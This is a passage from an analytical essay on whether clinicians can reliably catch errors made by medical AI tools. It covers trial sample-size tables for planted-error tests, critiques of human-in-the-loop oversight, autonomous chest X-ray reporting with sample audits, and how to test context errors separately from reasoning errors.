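A single detection rate doesn't show that the alert made any difference, since doctors might have caught 80% of the errors without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, a trial needs about 290 planted errors in each group before the correction. The next table includes the correction and assumes 20 cases a day, one planted error per hundred cases and r of 0.1:

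| Working days per doctor | Planted errors per doctor | Planted errors per group | Cases per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 440 | 44,000 | 73 |
| 60 | 12 | 610 | 61,000 | 51 |
| 120 | 24 | 960 | 96,000 | 40 |

A trial of about six months would therefore need some 80 doctors and 192,000 cases. That is a lot, but the Penda trial included 103 clinical officers, and a large health system could run such a trial with software its doctors already use. A single small hospital would have to join a trial with others or rely on results from elsewhere. Results from elsewhere may not apply, because the effect of an AI tool depends heavily on the screen design, the users' training and the setting.

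It is much easier to measure how often doctors reject correct advice, because nearly every case gives them a chance to do so. If they reject 2% of the correct answers in 9,300 cases, the margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points before correcting for differences between doctors. Experts would have to review fewer than 300 rejected answers to find out which were correct.

### The case against relying on clinicians

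These tests assume that clinicians should be checking the AI, which several critics dispute. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argued that human vigilance is too unreliable to be the main protection against AI errors. They wanted to design AI tools and clinical work to make vigilance more effective, which is also the purpose of engagement alerts.

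Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in the BMJ, they argue that clinical review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. In their example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI is right.

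An engagement alert could make a doctor's position worse. A disagreement alert would record that the software had warned her, but wouldn't tell her whether a patient's lump was cancer. Myers and his co-authors cite research showing that people consistently hold physicians more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, AI companies or regulators. A doctor who knows this has a reason to give in to the alert even when she thinks it's wrong.

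*Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that in hospitals, oversight under time pressure and institutional constraints often becomes cursory approval, which reassures everyone without protecting patients.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules giving the physician final responsibility don't reflect how modern medicine works. He cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time would struggle to notice that problem, but someone comparing results from several hospitals could find it quickly.

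### Narrower roles and AI without case-by-case review

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's short-term and long-term alternatives. In the short term, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. For instance, a hospital might make a nurse responsible for confirming that an AI dosing system has the patient's correct weight, but not for judging whether its formula is sound. The nurse can do this reliably, and someone else can check it.

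In the long term, Price wants FDA and medical organisations to test how AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can work safely where there are few medical experts. Experts would then check random samples of its output. This conflicts with FDA's current approach to software outside device regulation, which depends on the clinician being able to review each recommendation.

Products like this already exist. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes Oxipit software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while people regularly audit a sample. Oxipit is a client of Hardian, a consultancy, so Hardian's enthusiasm isn't independent evidence that the arrangement is safe. Hardian also acknowledges that manufacturers need stronger evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on an AI than to claim that they can review it.

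Audits have limits too. If auditors check 500 randomly chosen reports and find no errors, the AI could still be wrong in up to about 0.6% of cases, or 60 patients in 10,000 (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence). An audit can show that a system is getting worse, but it won't help most of the patients whose scans nobody looked at. Auditors would also be looking for rare errors in a reliable machine's output, which clinicians do badly. They should read each scan before seeing the AI's report, and have enough time to do it properly.

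### What clinicians know about the patient

The usual reply to these critics is that clinicians know things about their patients that the AI doesn't. Price says people usually presume that the clinician in the room knows the patient and the local health system. The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids had seen a dialysis catheter, and the clinical officer in Nairobi heard an abnormal heart sound that no software could have detected from her notes.

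This also limits what one can conclude from studies in which AI does better than doctors. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In the Everett trial, for example, the AI worked from written cases, so someone had already talked to the patient, done the examination and decided which facts to record.

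Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that human judgement can protect patients if clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. An alert can add a little to that knowledge by pointing out a doubtful answer, but it can't give a doctor more time with the patient or the authority to ignore a protocol.

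Clinicians' knowledge of context is a good reason to keep them involved, but it doesn't show that they can find rare errors in the AI's reasoning. A doctor may notice at once that a recommendation ignores something she has just seen, yet still approve a wrong dose because the previous 300 were right. Price's narrower roles would let her point out missing context without depending on her to catch rare errors.

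A trial could measure the two abilities separately. To create errors of context, researchers could withhold a fact from the AI that the clinician can see, such as the dialysis catheter. To create errors of reasoning, they could give the AI all the facts and plant a wrong conclusion. The trial would need at least 62 planted errors of each kind. If doctors caught 85% of the context errors but only 30% of the reasoning errors (illustrative figures), the hospital should keep relying on doctors for context and find another way to check the AI's reasoning.
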